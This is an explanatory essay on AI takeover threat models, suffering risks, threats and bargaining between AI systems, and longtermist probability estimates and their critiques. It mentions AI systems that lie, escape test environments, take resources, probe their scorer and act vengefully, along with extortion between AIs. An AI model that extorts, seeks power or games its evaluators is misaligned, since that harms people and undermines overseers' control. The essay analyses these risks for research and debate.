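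An AI with a benevolent goal could also cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe one that maximizes total happiness and estimates that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ lives. If designing painless workers took an extra year, the AI might use workers that suffered rather than delay the launch.

An AI that is indifferent to minds can also produce by-products of this kind, which weakens the claim that near misses are the greater danger. The by-products could also include pleasure. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that there might be happy subroutines too, but replies that people value happiness only when much else is in place, whereas they consider almost any intense suffering bad. On this view, a few seconds of joy in a mind with no past or future might not count for much. A total utilitarian who counted every moment of joy need not accept this reply, because it concerns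 what people value rather than what an AI would build.

### Threats between AI systems

Two AI systems could cause great suffering even if neither wanted it. Suppose one doesn't care about suffering and the other does. The indifferent system demands 100 units of resources and promises to create a billion miserable minds if the other refuses, which would use up 1 unit. If the chance that the other system gives in is q, the threat is worth making when

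100q > 1 − q

so q needs to be only about 1 per cent. If q is 5 per cent, the indifferent system should make the threat, and if it keeps its word it will end up creating the minds 95 times out of 100. A system that never gave in would be safe from such threats only if others knew this and believed it.

A better-aligned AI is a better target for threats, because if it has an exact idea of what people consider worst, someone can threaten it with exactly that. If an AI cared only about paperclips, nobody would have a reason to threaten people to influence it.

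The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the causes of war between rational human opponents would also apply to AI systems. Each side may be unsure how strong the other is or what it would accept. They may also have different but reasonable ideas of a fair bargain, especially if separate companies trained them without agreeing on a common standard. They could still end up in a fight that both would regret.

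Distance protects much less against these threats than it does against weapons. A civilisation can create the victims in its own territory and send only the threat, so the other side has nothing to shoot down. Distance does make threats slower and harder to check. If two civilisations were a million light-years apart, a demand and its answer would take two million years, and the target would have to decide whether to believe in victims it couldn't see. An AI that had taken over Earth would have no rivals nearby unless its own copies had developed different goals. These threats would therefore matter mainly before a takeover, when several AI systems might be competing, and much later, if the AI met aliens.

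One proposed defence is a surrogate goal. Developers would train an AI to treat some harmless event, such as the destruction of a worthless object, as if it were as bad as harm to what they really want to protect. Opponents would then threaten the object, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. This works only if opponents can get as much from the AI by threatening the object as by threatening people, since otherwise they will go back to threatening people. Related research in cooperative AI looks for bargaining methods that rival systems would each have reason to adopt. This research can help only if some developers can still choose how their systems bargain, so it would be of little use against an AI that was already out of control.

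### Cruelty and revenge

Some people enjoy hurting others, and many more believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites evidence that sadism often occurs alongside psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so sadists may be unusually good at getting power. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence could punish enemies for as long as the machines lasted. Such an AI would be aligned with its maker, so progress in alignment would make this outcome easier to achieve.

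A generous political settlement could also lead to suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of a superintelligence give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to use as they like. Among billions of owners, some would almost certainly create victims to torture. If everyone received a galaxy and one person in a million did this, torturers would control more than 8,000 galaxies.

An AI might also become vengeful through training. Competition between systems could favour those that retaliate, as evolution seems to have favoured retaliation in people, or a model could learn spite from human writing. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which displayed vengeful tendencies in 2023. As with the models trained on insecure code, it isn't clear how far such outbursts reflect goals the system would pursue over time.

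### How likely these outcomes are

The main objection is that an AI would have to go wrong in a very particular way to cause suffering. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most failures should leave an AI indifferent to it. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes this view. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He thinks far fewer failures would lead to such outcomes than to extinction, though he admits that this is partly a hope.

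The objection is strongest for an AI whose goals came from outside human culture. A model trained on human writing has already learned a great deal about suffering, so an error would only have to change what the model did with that knowledge. The insecure-code experiments make such a change look less far-fetched than it did in 2017, when Yudkowsky last updated the entry.

Another objection is that work to prevent extinction will prevent most of these outcomes anyway. Sotala and Gloor largely agree, and recommend general alignment research because hardly anyone wants a future full of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more doubtful, noting that alignment could increase near misses and help malevolent people, and that an AI with ordinary human values might still tolerate enormous suffering in minds unlike ours. People now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, most of them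 after living in conditions that few people would defend. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* (2026) similarly warns that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in its failings.

Few writers give probabilities, and none of the figures comes from data. Sotala and Gloor say that s-risks are about as probable as extinction but give no number for either. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its guide, considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. These views are compatible because Sotala and Gloor's definition includes civilisations in which only a tiny fraction of people suffer. Baumann, in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), concentrates on s-risks that he considers realistic and avoidable. According to Rozas's review of the book, Baumann thinks the risks are not negligible.

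Some well-known effective altruists privately estimated that the future will contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this ratio is far too high, partly because suffering could arise by so many routes that at least one is fairly likely to happen. If there were ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one would be 9.6 per cent. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would still be only one in 100,000, so ten routes don't make up for very low odds on each. Several of the routes are also far from independent, because they all require an AI indifferent to suffering to take control.

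### Keeping small errors away from the worst outcomes

Ordinary engineering could prevent the simplest sign errors. Error-correcting memory would catch a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, separate teams could write the same objective independently and compare the results, and developers could give raters a way to stop training. These measures wouldn't help if the developers had misunderstood what happiness is.

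Yudkowsky wants AI to be designed so that no small error leads to a fate worse than death. He accepts that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Developers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. But an AI can be useful without a description of the worst possible future, so he would leave that description out.

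He first considers a decoy. The designers could give the AI the objective

U = V + W

where W rates a certain pointless event, such as someone writing a particular meaningless string on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the sign were reversed, the AI would cover the universe with pieces of paper and leave people's real fears alone. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because a clever AI would realise that nobody would ever bother to create such paper unless its own objective mentioned it. It would therefore remove W when it designed its successor, and the protection would disappear. The designers could instead choose an event that sometimes happens by itself, but they would have to set its weight so that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing it. Surrogate goals face a similar problem, unless the AI recognises that they protect what it cares about and decides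 to keep them.

His preferred solution is an AI that carries out limited tasks, avoids any effect its operators haven't approved, and never tries to learn human values as a whole. If people trained it with examples, they would label both death and fates worse than death "bad", so that its objective didn't distinguish between them. Reversing the objective's sign might then lead to extinction, but the reversed objective wouldn't favor anything worse than death.

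One reader of the entry objected that such an AI would also be indifferent if it had to choose between extinction and something worse, and that it would refuse to help a dying patient who was begging for death. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since someone who values being free of pain must be comparing it with being in pain. It is no longer realistic to keep information about what people hate from language models. Developers could still try to keep it out of the objective, but they can't simply read a trained network's objective to check whether they succeeded.

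Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, considers how to make the outcome less terrible if alignment fails. He argues that avoiding very bad outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right. He and Sotala suggest, among other measures, a fallback goal, which is a simple and modest aim that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. Those checks would have to be acceptable to people with different values and trigger at the right time. The fallback also couldn't just be to reduce suffering, because a rival AI could then get its way by threatening to create more.

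## How plausible the literature considers these scenarios

People who give one probability for "AI doom" often combine three questions: how likely an AI takeover is, how likely the AI would then be to expand beyond Earth, and how likely that expansion would be to harm anyone there. Many researchers have published estimates for takeover, but there are almost none for expansion. Estimates for harm beyond Earth cover only parts of the question, such as whether aliens exist.

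### Estimates of a takeover

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers to their main question about extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results of a 2022 tournament between specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Joseph Carlsmith split the question into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The newsletter Future Matters reported a combined estimate from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Ord gave his own judgement in *The Precipice* (2020).

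Two researchers gave figures publicly in September 2026. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

| Who | Year | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% (median) |
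| Specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% (median) |
| AI researchers in the survey | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, no deadline | 5% (median), 16% (mean) |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, raised to over 10% in 2022 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century | 10% |
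| Hinton | 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | over 10% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |

Several of these figures are for extinction, which is a poor substitute for takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive and cause extinction in about a quarter of cases. If AI could cause extinction only through a takeover, that estimate and Hubinger's 10 per cent for extinction would together imply a chance of takeover above 40 per cent. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) compared AI with sets of events that seemed similar in advance, and also found that AI control over the world looked far more likely than human extinction.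 He calls this a rough exercise with many subjective choices.

In other estimates, "catastrophe" means something much smaller. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

### How much the surveys and tournaments are worth

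The survey of AI researchers is the largest source, but critics object to its wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking such questions about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies for the organisers that they used four versions of the question, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth. The answers are therefore fairly stable across wordings. However, the reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because all four versions mentioned extinction or a similar outcome.

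Who answers matters at least as much. When an audience at a public event at Harvard University was asked a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, probably in large part because worried people had chosen to attend. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or those who already worry may seek them out.

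The tournament included people with good forecasting records, but they had earned those records on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record on events in 2100. According to IDM, the tournament's estimate for extinction from AI alone was about 3 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate must have been lower, since they put the chance of extinction from all causes at only 1 per cent.

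Adversarial collaborations between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk have brought their views little closer, according to Koçak, Puranam and Truong's *Why They Disagree* (2026). In one, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent part of 2023 discussing their disagreement with 11 people who were concerned.

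*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answer of about 10 per cent is hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, including the estimates discussed here.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's estimate is the most useful one to disagree with, because he published his reasoning for each step. He assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

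| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power against its makers' wishes than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
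| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5 per cent. Without the last premise, which is a value judgement, the chance of a takeover is 5.4 per cent. Progress in AI agents has made it much easier to consider the first two premises settled than it was in 2021. If they are settled, the other four give about 10 per cent.

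Multiplying many steps can push an estimate down, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Six steps at 90 per cent each give a total of only 53 per cent. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he had adjusted the numbers to be consistent. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland argues that the bias remains because Carlsmith treats the world as safe unless several things go wrong. If people instead have to get several things right to reach safety, multiplying the steps makes safety look unlikely. Nate Soares, who reasons in this second way, put the risk above 77 per cent in his own review.

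Carlsmith treated his estimates as tentative. His results ranged from about 1 per cent with low inputs to 40 per cent with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

The 2026 statements are not backed by such calculations. Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome, while Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. The biologist and computer scientist Eric Xing adds that making a virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that most attempts would fail.

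Khlaaf's demand is reasonable, and people can meet it for the steps leading to extinction, even though nobody would be left to check the prediction of extinction itself. Carlsmith expected "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie, escape from test environments or take resources without permission. If capable systems never did any of this, his fourth premise would be much less plausible. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking and called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The attack on Hugging Face is closer to an example, although the agents were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked. Carlsmith also warns that a later lack of incidents could mislead people, because more capable systems would be better at predicting what their makers would detect.

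### Expansion and harm beyond Earth

None of the surveys and forecasts in the table covers expansion into space, and none of Carlsmith's premises is about it. The closest thing to an estimate is Riché's figure of one half for a misaligned AI, which he assumed for one case in his model.

Greenblatt's notes put the chance that industrial growth after a takeover would kill a large share of people at about 25 per cent, which implies that he considers such growth on Earth at least that likely. He treats it as the default, while allowing that AIs might dislike change or not care about growth. He adds that if several systems held power, one that wanted to expand would be enough to cause this growth unless the others stopped it. With ten systems, each independently 20 per cent likely to want expansion, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. If all ten were copies of one system, the chance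 would stay at 20 per cent.

Soares and Rob Bensinger (2022) sorted possible futures into seven bins, from "strong utopia" through "conscious meh" and "unconscious meh" to "strong dystopia". They gave probabilities for the bins under several assumptions, including that people build a misaligned superintelligence. But they define most of the bins by comparing what happens across the whole part of the universe we can reach. Their example of "unconscious meh" is a region full of tiny worthless objects. Because expansion is already part of these definitions, their probabilities can't be used as evidence for it.

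The best available figures for harm beyond Earth come from Sandberg and colleagues and imply a 15 to 61 per cent chance that somebody else exists in the observable universe. The chance that somebody exists within reach is smaller, and nobody has estimated how likely an AI from Earth would be to harm them. Stone guesses that superintelligence is 80 per cent likely to end a galactic civilisation, but this assumes that people have already settled the galaxy. Suffering is no easier to forecast. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* quotes Tomasik's estimate of a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

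### Multiplying the three probabilities

Let T be the chance of a takeover, E the chance of expansion beyond Earth given a takeover, and H the chance of harm to others out there given expansion. The chance of the whole scenario is

P = T × E × H

A sceptic and a worrier could set T at opposite ends of Carlsmith's range. The values for E are guesses, as is the sceptic's value for H. The worrier's value for H is near the top of what Sandberg and colleagues allow.

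| Factor | Sceptical | Worried | Result if only this factor takes its worried value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (T) | 1% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Expansion (E) | 10% | 90% | 0.009% |
| Harm to others (H) | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| All three | 0.001% | 18% | |

The answers differ by a factor of 18,000. Harm to others contributes the largest factor, 50, followed by takeover at 40 and expansion at 9. This order depends on the guesses. If a sceptic put the chance of expansion at 1 per cent, its factor would be 90, the largest of the three.

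The result also depends on who counts as harmed. If the people who would have settled other stars count, H is close to 100 per cent at both settings, provided that people would otherwise have gone. The scenario's chance is then 0.1 per cent for the sceptic and 36 per cent for the worrier, and takeover is the factor that matters most. If only beings who exist independently of the AI count, and the reachable universe is empty, H is zero whatever the other two factors are.

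### What the main longtermist works say about cosmic scale

The best-known longtermist books and papers mostly discuss the size of the universe to show what is at stake. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* uses it to show how much humanity could lose, and Ord's *The Precipice* explains why our potential is worth protecting by describing the galaxies people could reach. Neither gives a probability that a misaligned AI would settle those galaxies. Bostrom's argument that a system without rivals would have reason to expand comes closest to a forecast, but he puts no number on it.

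Carlsmith barely mentions cosmic scale. His last premise requires only that losing control of AI would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future, and he says he had not thought about that premise very much.

MacAskill uses the future's size to compare two ways of improving it. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he illustrates the argument with a chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent and a future that, if people survive, is less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. He calls these figures close to his own views. Treat the expected value as the product of the two:

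value = chance of surviving × quality of the future

If people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and their future would then achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value, the expected value is 0.08 of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, while making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80 per cent, would raise it to 0.80. The comparison holds however many galaxies people settle, because the size of the future multiplies both results equally.

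### Thorstad on cumulative risk

Suppose that each century is worth v and that humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, shows that the expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, they gain fr in the chance of reaching the next century. From that point, including the present century, the future is worth v/r. The gain is therefore

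fr × v/r = fv

Removing a tenth of this century's extinction risk is worth a tenth of a century of life, whether that risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Removing all of it is worth one century of life, which is a lot but far from astronomical. Someone who thinks the future is very dangerous therefore has less reason than they might expect to call preventing extinction overwhelmingly important.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to a much lower level q after this century, the gain becomes

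fr × v/q

If the risk this century is 20 per cent and is cut by a tenth, the gain is 0.1 centuries if the risk in later centuries stays at 20 per cent. The gain is 200 centuries if the later risk falls to one in 10,000 per century, and 20,000 centuries if it falls to one in a million. The argument therefore depends on whether the risk will fall sharply after what longtermists call a "time of perils". Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect so steep a fall. Supporters argue that space settlement or aligned superintelligence could bring it about, but Stone thinks settling space would raise the risk, and aligned superintelligence would have to be built first.

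In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad applies the same idea to Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by even one millionth of one percentage point would be worth an enormous number of lives. If this means the total risk over a billion years, the reduction is much harder to achieve than it sounds. To give humanity even that one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, people would have to hold the risk in every century to about 1.8 in a million. Thorstad also objects to assuming that people will fill all available space, since birth rates often fall as people grow richer. That objection is weaker for digital minds, whose numbers depend on whoever makes the copies.

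A misaligned AI that locked in its control of the galaxy for a billion years would rule out every human future. But if people stopped it, humanity would gain only as much of that time as it went on to survive.

Thorstad also disputes the first step of the scenario, an intelligence explosion in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that ideas get harder to find and that slow parts of the process hold back the rest. Rendall and colleagues name the paper as possibly among the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith answers that serious risk doesn't require an explosion, or even a single dominant system. Many AIs of similar ability could gradually come to run science and the economy, and could leave people in the position chimpanzees are in now.

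### Tarsney on how long effects last

Thorstad's model leaves out the possibility that each century will be worth more than the last. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, includes it by allowing for space settlement. He also assumes a yearly probability, r, of an event that cancels the difference a present action has made. If the action prevented extinction, that event could be a later extinction or the arrival of aliens who would have used the same resources anyway.

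On Earth alone, a difference worth 1 a year is worth 1/r in expectation. In space, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, because the settled region is a sphere that grows at a steady speed. If k is the number of stars in that sphere after one year's growth, the expected value is

k × ∫ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6k/r⁴

Halving r doubles the value on Earth but multiplies the value in space by 16. For example, suppose settlement starts now and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, there are 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, and each settled star is worth as much as Earth.

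| Chance per year that the effect ends | Value on Earth alone | Value with settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 Earth-years | 10,000 Earth-years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 Earth-years | 100 million Earth-years |

Space settlement therefore matters a great deal, but only if the effects of present actions last. Tarsney concludes that maximising expected value generally favours work on the far future. On some plausible views of the world, though, nearly all of that expected value comes from a tiny chance that people settle a huge region of space and that events that cancel the effects of present actions are extremely rare.

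Finnveden and colleagues would reply that AI makes a very low r much more plausible, because it could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. This argument supports both the scenario's fourth claim and longtermism, so anyone who thinks goals would change as they spread between the stars has to give both less weight.

### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Bostrom himself described the danger of relying on tiny chances of huge payoffs. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks this almost impossible, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal puts the odds at one in ten quadrillion, a promise of 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days is worth 100 days on average, so by that reasoning he should hand over the wallet.

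Bostrom's estimates for the Virgo Supercluster imply 10⁴⁵ digital lives over a billion years. Someone who gave that figure only a one in ten billion chance of being right would still get 10³⁵ expected lives, which would outweigh everything they were confident about.

This kind of reasoning is hard to reject. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine someone who has one year to live and can trade it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. The trade looks good, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the person has about two chances in 10²² of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once. Anyone who doesn't accept this result must either refuse one of the trades, giving up a vast gain to avoid a very small extra risk, or deny that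 if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find accepting the result and both alternatives very unattractive.

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that a tiny chance of an enormously good outcome can be better than a certain, modest one. He argues that theories that reject this view have worse problems. Some of them make the right choice depend on how much value there was in distant places and times that the choice can't affect.

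The objection is a weak reason not to worry about a takeover, since even the lowest estimates in the table are around 1 per cent. It is stronger when one person is deciding what to do. Suppose someone's career would lower the chance of a takeover by one in a billion. On Greenblatt's guess that half of the 8.3 billion people now alive would die, that career saves about four lives on average, which is worthwhile even if space settlement is ignored. If Bostrom's digital minds are counted, it saves up to 10³⁶. Anyone who bases the decision on the second figure is relying on expected value in the kind of case where Beckstead and Thomas show that it causes problems.

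### Whether the subject is a distraction

Other critics object mainly to the attention this reasoning gets. Scientific American reports the complaint that speculative future scenarios draw discussion, research and regulation away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights. Koçak and colleagues mention similar criticism from people concerned about jobs and misinformation.

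Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* replies that a catastrophe matters because it would kill large numbers of people alive today. Its author suspects that longtermist arguments persuade only a small, rather intellectual minority, and says they don't guide the daily decisions of people who build new technology. If that is right, the objection applies far more to discussion of galactic scenarios than to work on AI takeover.

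Koçak and colleagues' findings also suggest that the two camps differ less in values than the objection implies. They used language models to break down arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, mainly over forecasts and causal claims. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and people who think the whole subject is a diversion may be less likely to discuss it there.

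The complaint could still be partly right, because attention and money are limited. A regulator with ten inspectors can't send all of them to check both hiring software and safeguards against takeover. But some measures, such as outside testing before release and mandatory incident reporting, serve both purposes, and neither of these depends on what might happen in other galaxies.

### Whether cosmic scale changes any decision

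Most decisions about AI can be made by considering only the harm on Earth. If a takeover has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would kill half of humanity, the expected death toll is more than 40 million. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People can agree or disagree with that position without a view on whether AI could spread to other galaxies.

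The cosmic scale of the harm starts to matter when safety becomes very expensive. A programme that lowered the chance of a takeover from 1 to 0.9 per cent would save about four million lives on average. If other programmes could save a life for $5,000, this programme would be worth up to about $21 billion for the sake of people alive now. Spending more would need further justification, such as the lives of future people, who need not live in space. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill arrives at 80 trillion future people by assuming that humanity keeps its present numbers and lasts as long as a typical mammal species.

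The longest delay to AI worth accepting also depends on whether future people count morally, as in Barnett's example of postponing a cure for ageing.

The two views also differ on an AI that takes over but spares people. Greenblatt thinks keeping everyone alive would probably slow such an AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of its eventual resources. Making AI care about people even that much could prevent most of the deaths on Earth, but it would save almost nothing if the outcome is judged by what happens to the galaxies, because the AI would still take the rest.

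Only a few projects depend entirely on events beyond Earth. They include Riché's "Plan B", which would train AI not to settle space, and rules for interstellar settlement, though the first launch is probably far enough away that people could wait to write them. Even Greenblatt, who expects a takeover to make the wider future much worse, doubts that the exact share of people it would kill should change what anyone does now.
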